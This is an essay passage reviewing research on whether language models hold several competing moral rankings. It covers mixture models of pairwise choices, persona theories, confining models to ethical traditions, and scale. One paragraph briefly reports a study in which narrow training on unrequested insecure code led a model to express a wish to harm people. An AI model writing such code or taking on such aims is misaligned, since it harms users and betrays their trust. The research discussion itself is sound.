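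A mixture of rankings can break this rule. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C 60% of the time and the ranking C, A, B the other 40%. A beats B 100% of the time because it comes first in both rankings' ordering of the two. A and B each beat C only under the first ranking, so each does so 60% of the time. The rule requires A to beat C 100% of the time. Even if A beat B only 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula would give A a 99.3% chance against C. The majority choices still form the consistent order A, B, C, so a search for circular preferences would not detect the violation.

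A model that switches among three consistent rankings can have circular preferences overall. If it follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B a third of the time, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for voters, whose majority preferences can be circular even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

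However, a violation of the rule does not prove that a model has several rankings. Suppose a model must choose which of two pedestrians a car will hit. It always picks an old woman who crossed on red over an old woman who crossed on green, because they differ in nothing else. But it finds any old woman hard to compare with a young athlete, so it picks each woman over the athlete only about half the time. The rule requires it to pick the woman who crossed on red over the athlete every time. The model breaks the rule with a single set of priorities, because its uncertainty about how old women compare with the athlete affects both women at once, which statisticians call correlated noise.

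### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues suspected that language models contain several rankings, because millions of authors with incompatible values wrote the pre-training text and many raters with different values supplied the post-training feedback. The researchers call the result a "parliament of thoughts", but they claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not that separate mechanisms produce them.

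The experiment covered seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and four tasks. In two tasks, the models judged which of two American cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In the other two, they judged which of two jokes was funnier and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should sacrifice. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on self-driving cars, and differed in traits such as age, sex, occupation and whether they were crossing legally. Each task had 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs. Every model judged each pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four prompts, with random letters as labels.

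The researchers then worked out how many violations a single noisy ranking could produce. They ordered the items by how often each one won and modeled the probability of a win as a function of the gap between two items, requiring only that a wider gap never make a win less likely. From this fit they simulated 1,000 sets of answers. The real answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones in all 27 combinations of model and task with reported figures, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

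The excess violations were larger on the moral dilemmas than on the jokes or the cities for all seven models. They were also larger than on the half-lives for five of the six models with figures for both. Inherited fragmentation predicts this pattern, but the researchers did not match the tasks for difficulty. A model that knows the cities answers with near certainty, which leaves little room for violations. The pedestrians also share traits, as the two old women do, so correlated noise is more likely in the moral task than in the others.

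To find out whether several rankings would explain the answers better, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture. In their statistical model, each answer begins with a random draw from up to five rankings. The language model then either tosses a coin or chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the scores for that ranking. If ranking *k* has weight *π*ₖ, the effective number of rankings is

exp(−Σ *π*ₖ log *π*ₖ),

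which is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 5 when five rankings have equal weight.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6† | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5† | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8† | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
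| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0† |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

† The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The values near 5 are the least reliable. On artificial data with a known answer, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

The researchers also checked whether the mixture could predict choices it had not been fitted to. They held out a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture and a single ranking to the rest, and used each to predict the held-out choices, repeating this until every pair had been held out. The mixture predicted the choices at least as well as the single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent on the jokes and the cities.

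On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had a single outlook, which spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Human participants' choices split into two main outlooks and a minor third one. The largest, with 59% of the weight, was similar to Gemma 4's. The second, with 26%, sacrificed children and pregnant women to spare law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors. The human outlooks may belong to different groups of people, since the data pool many participants. Gemma 3 12B, an older, smaller model, matched neither of the main human outlooks. One of its rankings spared pregnant women but sacrificed children in strollers.

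### Several outlooks or several mistakes?

Four of the seven models needed several rankings for city populations and several for half-lives, although neither involves values. Chawla and colleagues conclude that multiple rankings reflect "structured confusion" in factual tasks and pluralism in moral ones.

The results for cities are good evidence of confusion. Denver is the nineteenth largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B put it third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its main ranking. Triples of cities that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple. This looks like a persistent mistake about Denver rather than a different view of what makes a city large.

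But the researchers have no comparable evidence that the moral rankings are free of such mistakes. They accept that nobody has independently validated the rankings, so they call one set pluralism and the other confusion mainly because of the subject of the task. The joke results fit this reading poorly, because people's tastes in humour differ widely, yet the models needed fewer rankings for jokes, on average, than for either factual task. Gemma 3's treatment of pregnant women and children in strollers also looks more like the Denver mistake than a moral principle.

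A better test would use the pedestrians' traits. If a ranking reflects a moral outlook, a short rule about age, status and legality should reproduce most of it and also predict choices about new pedestrians. If two rankings differ only over a few odd cases, confusion is the better explanation. Researchers should test the factual rankings in the same way, because some might also follow a sensible rule, such as ranking cities by metropolitan area.

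Another problem is that in eight combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 on the moral dilemmas, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, but the answers still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single noisy ranking allows. Either something other than a mixture caused those violations, or the fitting procedure missed some rankings. Correlated noise is a plausible cause, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish it from a true mixture.

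Differences between the prompts may also have produced some of the rankings. Two of the four prompts gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian, and the mixture combined answers from all four. If a model judged jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, the mixture could contain two rankings even if each prompt produced only one.

The study's most serious gap is that it never observed a model applying one outlook to several cases. The models judged each pair in a separate prompt, and the mixture used only the total number of wins for each pair. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, distinguishes two kinds of theory for experiments on people. In the first, a person draws a new ranking for every choice. In the second, the person keeps one set of preferences for a whole block of choices and sometimes makes errors.

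The earlier example, with the ranking A, B, C used 60% of the time and C, A, B used 40%, shows how to test this in a model. A researcher asks for two choices in the same reply, B against C and A against C. If the model uses one ranking for the whole reply, C wins both 40% of the time and neither 60% of the time. If the model draws a new ranking for each choice, C wins both only 16% of the time and wins exactly one 48% of the time. C wins each comparison 40% of the time in either case, so the researcher can detect a lasting outlook only by looking at how the two choices combine. The researcher would still have to rule out repetition, in which the model picks C again because it has just written "C".

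### How wording could select an outlook

So far the weights on the outlooks have been fixed. If a model inherits fragments from its text, the weights should also depend on the prompt, since wording that belongs to one outlook would make that outlook more likely. The probability of a verdict is then

P(verdict | prompt) = Σ *w*ₖ(prompt) × P(verdict | outlook *k*),

where *w*ₖ is the weight on outlook *k* and the weights add up to 1.

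Suppose a model has one outlook that puts honesty first and another that puts loyalty first, and it is asked about someone who lies to the police to protect a brother. Under the honesty outlook, the model answers "at fault" with probability 0.9, and under the loyalty outlook, with probability 0.2. If the framing of the question gives the honesty outlook a weight of 0.8 and the loyalty outlook 0.2, the model answers "at fault" 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). If another framing changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, it does so 48% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2). The more common verdict changes from "at fault" to "not at fault", although the probabilities under each outlook stay the same.

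This explanation is too flexible to test on one case, because some pair of weights will fit any rate between 20% and 90%. Applying it to several cases produces predictions that could easily be wrong. The table adds two cases with invented probabilities of "at fault".

| Case | Honesty outlook | Loyalty outlook | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to protect a brother | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
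| Reporting a brother to the police | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Stealing from a brother | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The new framing makes blame less likely for lying and more likely for reporting, and does not change it for stealing. In each case, the change in the probability of blame equals the change in the first outlook's weight multiplied by the difference between the two outlooks' probabilities of blame. A general shift towards "not at fault" could not produce these results, because it would move every case in the same direction.

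**A new framing should therefore change the weights but not the outlooks.** To test this, a researcher can estimate the outlooks from several framings, then introduce a new one and estimate its weights from half the cases. With the outlooks held fixed, those weights should predict the verdicts in the other half about as well as newly fitted outlooks would. The test also assumes that a framing has similar weights across cases. If every case could have its own weights, the prediction would again be untestable. The researcher should run the same test on disputed non-moral questions, since the example of the cities shows that a mixture can fit answers that have nothing to do with values.

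The closest experiment, reported in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave a discouraging result. The researchers asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer as particular kinds of people. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how far this shifted the odds between two answers. They then fitted a pattern to how training had strengthened or weakened each shift, and checked whether it still held when the prompt changed. When the wording changed, a newly fitted pattern predicted answers to new questions better than the old one in all six pairs of models, even after the old one was rescaled. Comparing prompts within a single trained model gave a similar result. When only the examples in the prompt changed, the old pattern often remained useful.

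The old patterns survived rewording less well than one might have expected if rewording left the outlooks unchanged. However, the experiment measured how personal attributes affect opinions, decisions and social judgments, not outlooks on moral dilemmas. It is more useful for showing how a shared average effect can inflate correlations. The old and new patterns correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but at 0.15 to 0.63 once the researchers removed the average effect that the patterns shared. Two sets of outlooks could look nearly identical for the same reason, so researchers should judge them by how well they predict new verdicts.

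### Models that play characters

The idea that context selects an outlook appears in earlier research on how models play characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and keeps it in mind. A model need not choose an object. It can give any answer consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some objects. Shanahan et al. argued that a model similarly holds a set of possible characters "in superposition", which the conversation narrows, though they did not mean that each character exists explicitly inside the model.

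On this account, a model need not have an outlook before it starts to answer a moral question. An opening sentence about a son's duty, for example, would make some characters unlikely, and the rest of the reply would be in keeping with the characters that remained. Each reply should then be fairly consistent, but separate replies to the same question may differ. Researchers could detect this pattern by asking for several choices in one reply.

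In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a model with only pre-training mathematically, as a mixture over speakers weighted by context. This is the weighted sum above with speakers in place of outlooks. They argue that post-training makes the model's personality largely independent of context, because developers want an assistant with one voice. If so, moral wording should sway a model less after post-training than before.

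Even before post-training, a model does not always adopt the outlook its context calls for. In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise texts from different cultures (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026). The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and turned a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice about what women are naturally like. If the context had fully determined the outlook, the summaries should have kept the values of the originals. These are selected examples from an old model, but they suggest that an outlook common in the training text can dominate even when the prompt strongly favours another.

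*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes what post-training does to this mixture. It argues that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of its evidence is that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. A model that learns to write insecure code that users haven't asked for may go on to express a wish to harm people, as if training had made a malicious character more likely. *Story Imprinting* (2026) provides related evidence. After models were trained only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant took on some of the characters' traits and habits.

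A single Assistant with settled values should give steadier moral verdicts than many characters would, but Marks and colleagues allow for inconsistency. They cite research in which emotional conversations moved a model's internal activity away from the region typical of the Assistant. They also consider a "router" view, in which post-training teaches the model to choose between characters according to the situation. A router that responded to moral vocabulary would produce the changing weights in the formula.

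Their account also suggests how a single character could give inconsistent answers. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues guess that the model had learned to portray the Assistant both as someone who answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions and as someone who knows arithmetic. They compare the model to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. A model could contradict itself about loyalty in the same way, without having rival outlooks.

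*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to MacIntyre's language. It defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and requires consistent values but not identical behaviour. It describes a hypothesis that post-training assembles the Assistant from "fragments of many speakers' personas", and warns that the result might be a patchwork with values nobody intended. However, these fragments come from individual speakers, and two speakers from the same tradition may have very different personalities.

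The evidence that post-training reduces the effect of context is mixed. Kang and colleagues found that trained assistants gave high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to what people had written, while models without post-training gave the two nearly equal probability. This shows that the assistants' range of replies had narrowed, but not that context no longer affected their values. Zhou and colleagues found that training often made models respond more strongly to an explicit description of a person. In one model, an early stage of post-training strengthened the response for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task. An assistant may thus have a steadier default character and yet more readily play another when instructed. The direct test is to give a model the same moral cases, in the same framings, before and after post-training.

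### What the insides of models contain

If a model has outlooks, researchers might look for them in its internal activity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined 14 models for five of the six concerns in Moral Foundations Theory, leaving out liberty. For each concern, the study found a direction in each model's activity by comparing scenarios about that concern with other scenarios. It then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

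All five directions were present in all seven models without post-training. The study reports that every direction ranked a post about the relevant concern above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the separation could be slight. Post-training then changed the directions differently in different models. Care became more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, while all five concerns became less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that directions for character traits form early in pre-training and can still change a model's behaviour after post-training.

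The directions for moral concerns also affect what models answer. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, strengthening the direction raised the model's score on the matching part of a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion, and weakening it lowered the score. A prompt that strengthened the loyalty direction in the same way could therefore change a verdict.

That mechanism would not require separate outlooks. An outlook includes both moral concerns and how much each one counts against the others. If wording can raise or lower the weight of each concern by any amount, the model's priorities vary continuously, and a statistical mixture would simplify that range into a few rankings. Asking the model for a complete ranking in a single reply, many times over, could help distinguish the two possibilities. The rankings should form a few clusters if the model has a few distinct outlooks,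 and spread out if its priorities vary continuously.

Different characters played by the same model also seem to share some of the mechanisms for making choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks a model would choose in its default role as an assistant. They then told the model to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences correlated weakly and negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). The probe still predicted the evil character's preferences better than chance, with a correlation of 0.24. In Gemma-3-27B, they also added the probe's direction to the model's activations on the words describing one task and subtracted it on the words describing the other. Across six characters, the average chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% to about 95%, depending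 on the strength and sign of the change.

The characters apparently share part of an internal signal for "preferred" even though they prefer different things. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of deeper preferences common to every character. Their experiments involved choices between tasks, not moral verdicts, but they are another reason to think that rival outlooks could exist in one model without separate mechanisms. *R²A* (2026) likewise notes that its formula, which divides a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and acting it out, does not require two modules.

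### Could a component be a tradition?

None of the components researchers have found so far is a tradition in MacIntyre's sense of a living argument. A component in the Chawla study is a list of 50 scores for sacrificing pedestrians, with no reasons, no record of earlier disputes, and no way to settle a new one. The moral directions inside models are even further from a tradition, because each represents a single concern.

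Components also need not match traditions one to one, so the number of components may not equal the number of traditions. A utilitarian might spare a child because the child has more years to live, and a Christian might do so because the strong owe protection to the weak. If their rankings were nearly identical, the mixture would merge them into one component. Two Thomists who disagree about whether breaking the law weakens a pedestrian's claim could end up in different components.

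This is consistent with inherited fragmentation, since a fragment of a lost tradition should look roughly like a set of priorities without supporting reasons. But an arbitrary set of priorities would look the same. To connect a component with a tradition, researchers would need to show that it comes with that tradition's characteristic reasons, that the tradition's vocabulary increases its weight, and that it predicts verdicts on cases where the tradition disagrees with its rivals. As a first step, Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for recurring themes in the reasoning that models write before they choose. If the reasoning behind the two choices about the child mentioned years of life in some runs and a duty to the weak in others, researchers could distinguish outlooks that they can't separate using the rankings alone.

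## Confining a model to one ethical tradition

If conflict between traditions makes a model's moral verdicts unstable, a model that reasons within one tradition should contradict itself less. A researcher can confine a model to a tradition by instructing it to follow that tradition, fine-tuning it on the tradition's texts, or training a new model on a restricted collection of text. Researchers have tried something like all three, but hardly any measured flip rates, and most confined the model to a textbook theory or a historical period rather than a tradition in MacIntyre's sense.

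### Why fewer flips would not be enough

Any firm rule will make a model more consistent. If a model is instructed to give every kidney to whoever has waited longest, it will recommend Ben regardless of how the case is worded. Its low flip rate will be evidence only that it can follow a rule.

Adding worked examples to the prompt can make a model's moral judgments more consistent, even when the examples are arbitrary. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave a small model, Gemma-4 4B, difficult moral choices and then swapped the order of the options. The model changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases without examples, 4.3% with a few arbitrary examples, and 2.1% with examples chosen for the purpose.

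The prediction must therefore be that confining a model to a tradition lowers its flip rate more than other fixed instructions do. Testing this requires two control texts, each as long as the summary of the tradition. One is a rulebook with no moral content, such as a punctuation guide, which measures the effect of a long prompt. The other is an invented moral code, perhaps that of a fictional island whose people put guests before relatives and relatives before honesty. The code should settle as many test cases as the tradition does. The table gives invented flip rates for three possible outcomes.

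| Instructions | Any long text helps | Any firm ranking helps | The tradition helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Punctuation guide | 12% | 23% | 23% |
| Invented moral code | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Thomism | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With 400 cases, the six-point gap in the last column would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

Inconsistency could fall equally under Thomism and the island code even if models inherit it from the fragmented moral language of their training text. Both texts replace many competing sets of priorities with one, so both should remove conflicts between traditions. On MacIntyre's account, a tradition in good order can also extend its standards to problems nobody foresaw, so Thomism should have its largest advantage in cases that neither text covers.

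Familiarity could produce the same advantage, because a model's training text includes centuries of commentary on Aquinas and nothing about the island. A better comparison might be the code of a knightly order in a popular fantasy series, which fans have discussed at length but nobody lives by. The researcher should also ask the matched non-moral questions under every set of instructions. If following Aquinas also made a model's estimates of the cost of a bridge more consistent, the effect would have little to do with morality.

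People trained in the tradition should then score the answers, without knowing which instructions or wording produced them. A flip count measures how steady a model is, but not how faithful it is to the tradition. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model to argue dilemmas from five assigned theories, including Kant's. Its answers became more decisive, with many more uses of "must" and "should", and 86% of the measured changes in style went in the same direction under all five theories. Kantian vocabulary in the Kantian answers fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. A good Kantian argument need not use Kant's terms, so someone trained in Kantian ethics would have to judge whether the answers became less faithful to Kant.

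### Instructing the model

Instructing a model to follow one ethical tradition takes only a page of text in the prompt. But the model keeps everything else it has learned, so it can revert to a rival tradition at any point.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) found that when models were prompted to follow deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by duties and rules, their answers conflicted with their explanations in 14% of cases. The figure was below 6% when they were prompted to follow utilitarianism or virtue ethics. The deontological rules often forbade harming innocent people, but models switched to weighing consequences when the stakes were high.

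Models can also fail to use moral considerations that they selected themselves. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had models pick relevant considerations from a list of 37, which included whole ethical theories, and then reason from their selection. In a sample of English answers, Qwen3-4B used only 52% of the considerations it had picked, and 61% after further training. Prompting alone raised the average score on three sets of dilemmas by 0.8 points for one model and lowered it by 0.5 and 3.5 points for two others. Adding the training improved all three. The method mixes theories, so it does not test confinement to one tradition, but the results suggest that a prompt describing Aquinas's ethics may not keep a model within that tradition for long.

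How well a model can follow such an instruction depends on the theory. For *MoReBench* (2025), moral philosophers wrote marking schemes for 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. Each scheme lists points that reasoning under the theory should make or avoid. The 14 models averaged 65.9 out of 100 for Kantian ethics, 64.8 for utilitarianism, 58.0 for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. Scores for virtue ethics ranged from 27.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7 for Qwen3-235B. Part of that gap may come from the grading method, because the benchmark graded the reasoning before the final answer, and closed models such as Gemini usually show only a summary of it. A model could also satisfy the whole marking scheme and still reach a different verdict when the wording changed.

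Nokhiz and colleagues came closest to testing consistency within one theory. For each of four scenarios, they wrote nine prompts, three each in the style of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They then compared every pair of answers a model gave to the same scenario in the same style. Across three models, with 36 pairs per style, their results add up to 9 contradictions for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics. The 78% they highlight is 7 of 9 pairs, all from one scenario about lying to a mother with dementia.

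The experiment has no unconfined condition, so it can't show whether confinement helps. The prompts also never named a school of ethics. One "deontological" prompt about the mother stressed the duty to tell the truth, and another stressed the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Some of the contradictions are doubtful too. Llama wrote in one answer that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and in another that it depended on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm. The researchers counted these answers as conflicting, although both can be true.

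Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason better when they keep to one ethical theory, an idea they trace to MacIntyre. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, either combining theories freely or following one of the five theories in MoReBench. With step-by-step prompts, keeping to one theory lowered the models' average accuracy from 60.8% to 53.4%. With free-form answers, it made almost no difference (53.8% against 54.0%).

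These results do not count against the prediction, because accuracy here meant agreement with the benchmarks' labels. A perfectly consistent utilitarian would sometimes disagree with those labels, and five consistent theorists who disagreed with one another could not all match them.

In another experiment, more relevant to consistency, Huang and colleagues took 40 pieces of reasoning, half of which kept to one main theory while the rest switched between theories. They challenged each conclusion in three ways, including an appeal to authority. The models revised their judgment in 68% of challenges when the reasoning had kept to one theory, and in 88% when it had switched. But nobody had confined the models to one theory, so the reasoning that kept to one may have come from easier cases.

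### Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning takes more resources than prompting, but the model no longer needs a prompt telling it which tradition to follow. It retains what it learned in pre-training, and the fine-tuning data can introduce further contamination from other traditions.

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, one each to follow utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They found 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the act that matched its theory, lost 1 for choosing the other act, and earned up to 2 for using the theory's typical words. The test prompts mentioned no theory.

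On a scale from 0 to 1, the utilitarian copy's alignment with its theory rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue-ethics copy never improved on its starting score of 0.586. The formula behind these scores magnifies differences between theories, so they are not percentages of matching choices. An and Du also report each copy's best test score during training, and the deontological copy's score declined after the halfway point.

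Part of this success could come from a shortcut, which is to always choose the second act. Across all 680 dilemmas, the deontological choice was the first act 75% of the time, while the utilitarian choice was the first act 59% of the time. The difference is about 110 dilemmas, nearly all of which must be among the 171 on which the theories disagree. A model that always chose the second act would therefore match utilitarianism in at least about 64% of those 171. Its flip rate would also be zero, as long as the order of the acts stayed the same.

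An and Du did not reword the dilemmas, so they could not measure a flip rate. They also used Claude Sonnet 4 to determine what each theory recommended. Their copies therefore learned a modern model's version of utilitarianism, including any inconsistency in it.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, used historical texts instead of labels. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they continued the pre-training of the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3 on writing from that century, which produced 18 models. But Llama 3 had already been trained on a vast amount of modern text, and the models then learned to follow instructions from recent examples that GPT-4 had helped to select. Qiu and colleagues scored the models on 19 dimensions of value but did not score their consistency.

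Text from a single century can contain competing ethical traditions. For example, the emphasis on religion in the ProgressGym collection peaks in the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants were arguing about where moral and religious authority lay.

### Training from scratch on old text

Training from scratch is the only way to keep modern text out of a model's pre-training. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text published before 1931. The collection contains 260 billion tokens, according to the model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10²² operations, or roughly 14,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which some universities could afford.

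Suitable text is harder to find than computing power. Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* has around two million words, and talkie was trained on about a hundred thousand times as much text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two smaller historical models trained on 54 and 80 billion tokens. A model trained only on Thomist writing would probably not learn enough language to take the test, and adding general text would reintroduce the rival traditions.

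Modern influence can also return after pre-training. Talkie's developers used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias to teach it to answer questions, but then had a language model judge its replies.

A more serious problem is that a 1931 cutoff is too late. MacIntyre places the break-up of moral language in the Enlightenment, and by 1931 English readers had Locke, Bentham, Mill and translations of Kant. Talkie's training text presumably contains the same rival arguments as a modern model's. The ProgressGym models for the earliest centuries were trained on text that predates the break-up, but they started as copies of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text.

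Talkie has a useful control, a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation. If moral language became more fragmented during the twentieth century, the modern model should change its answers more often than talkie on moral questions but not on others. Nobody appears to have run this comparison. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) collected talkie's verdicts on 12 moral questions, chosen from about 420 candidate wordings partly because they made sense in both 1930 and the present. But it took only one answer to each question, so it can't show even how often talkie's answers vary by chance.

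Comparing talkie with an ordinary chatbot instead would confuse the effect of old text with the effect of a weaker model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how many bits per byte models needed to encode text from before their own cutoff dates, where fewer bits mean better prediction. The assistant version of talkie needed 1.32 and Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.86. The texts may not have been equally hard to predict, but a model that predicts language poorly may often flip its judgments for reasons unrelated to morality.

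### Religious sources

Religious traditions fit MacIntyre's definition of a tradition much better than a textbook theory or a publication date, because they have communities, practices and long records of argument. Most tests based on these traditions measure what models know about them or whether the models' advice suits believers.

Islamic sources have received the most attention. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) draws on 38 foundational legal texts spanning more than 1,200 years. According to *JaleesBench* (2026), the best model got 68% of that benchmark right and fabricated material in 21% of its answers. On a separate test of agreement with consensus Sunni principles, the best model scored 66.5%. If a model is wrong about a third of the law, it will often depart from the law even when told to follow it. Teaching the model through its prompt, known as in-context learning, may not solve this,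 since *IslamicLegalBench* reports that it failed.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) scored models separately on the four main Sunni schools of law and found uneven performance. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) suggests that models' leanings towards particular schools probably reflect the mix of texts in their training data.

*FaithfulBench* (2026) cites a case study on Catholicism in which models reduced distinct theological claims to general perspectives. This could make a model look very consistent. If it answered every dilemma with a call for compassion and honest conversation, it would never contradict itself, but a Catholic theologian would learn nothing about Catholic teaching from its answers.

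There is even less evidence on Confucian and Buddhist ethics. No published experiment appears to have confined a model to Confucian or Buddhist sources and measured how often it contradicted itself. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, intended for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs. Chinese writing from before 1840 includes Buddhist and Daoist works as well as Confucian ones, so the cutoff would not isolate Confucianism.

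One result from *MET* shows why specialists should do the scoring. Lee and colleagues found that contractarianism was among the most helpful considerations for dilemmas in Korean and Chinese, and linked this to a Confucian view of obligations as mutual contracts. A Confucian scholar might well object that children never agreed to their duties to their parents.

### Which bodies of thought count as traditions?

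People within a living tradition disagree, so a model can sometimes change its answer and still be faithful to that tradition. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) notes that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools of law. It therefore tests only questions with a single answer grounded in a text. This restriction makes scoring reliable but leaves out the disputes that matter most for MacIntyre's thesis.

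Scorers could instead list every answer that the tradition accepts for each case. They could then count a change from one school's ruling to another's separately from a change to a ruling that no school accepts. Disagreement between jurists does not excuse every change, though, because an individual jurist will not normally rule differently on the same facts from one day to the next. To test for that kind of consistency, researchers can tell the model to follow a single school.

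A model that follows a textbook theory such as Kantian ethics or utilitarianism may be confined to a fragment, because both theories came out of the Enlightenment project that MacIntyre thinks failed. Some experiments reduce even Aristotle's ethics to a fragment. An and Du, for example, reduce virtue ethics to asking what kind of person one should be, with the goal of developing one's character, and leave out the practices and community that MacIntyre thinks give the virtues their content.

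Experiments with fragments are still informative, since a model that used only one fragment should also reverse its judgments less often. If strict Kantian instructions worked as well as Thomist ones, even on unforeseen cases, a single starting point would seem to matter more than a living tradition behind it.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that liberalism, which began as an attempt to free people from tradition, has become a tradition itself. Companies often train assistants to present several views, respect users' choices and avoid taking sides on contested questions, much as a liberal might want. This makes it harder to choose a baseline, because an "unconfined" assistant may already be following a tradition.

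A researcher could check whether the model already reasons as a liberal by instructing it to follow the tradition of Locke, Mill and Rawls. If these instructions barely changed its verdicts and flip rate, while Thomist instructions changed both, the original comparison was probably between liberalism and Thomism. A higher flip rate without instructions might then reflect liberalism's reluctance to rank rival ideas of the good life.

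## Checking whether larger models are more coherent

A model might also become consistent without any instructions, because its developers made it larger. Large and small models learn from similar text, so they encounter much the same moral disagreements. If preferences become more orderly as models grow, then training on divided text does not have to make a model incoherent. The argument for inherited fragmentation could then no longer assume that training never leads a model to rank or reconcile the pieces of moral language.

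Larger models usually get more post-training too, and most researchers rank models by their scores on general tests rather than by number of parameters. Evidence about "scale" is therefore mostly evidence about overall capability.

### One scale of value for 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with scale comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They usually gave each model the same prompt ten times, and presented the outcomes in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, an algorithm picked the most informative ones, such as pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value.

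The researchers then fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a position on one scale of value. In their version, the utility of outcome *x* varies from one choice to the next around a mean *μ*ₓ, with variance *σ*ₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

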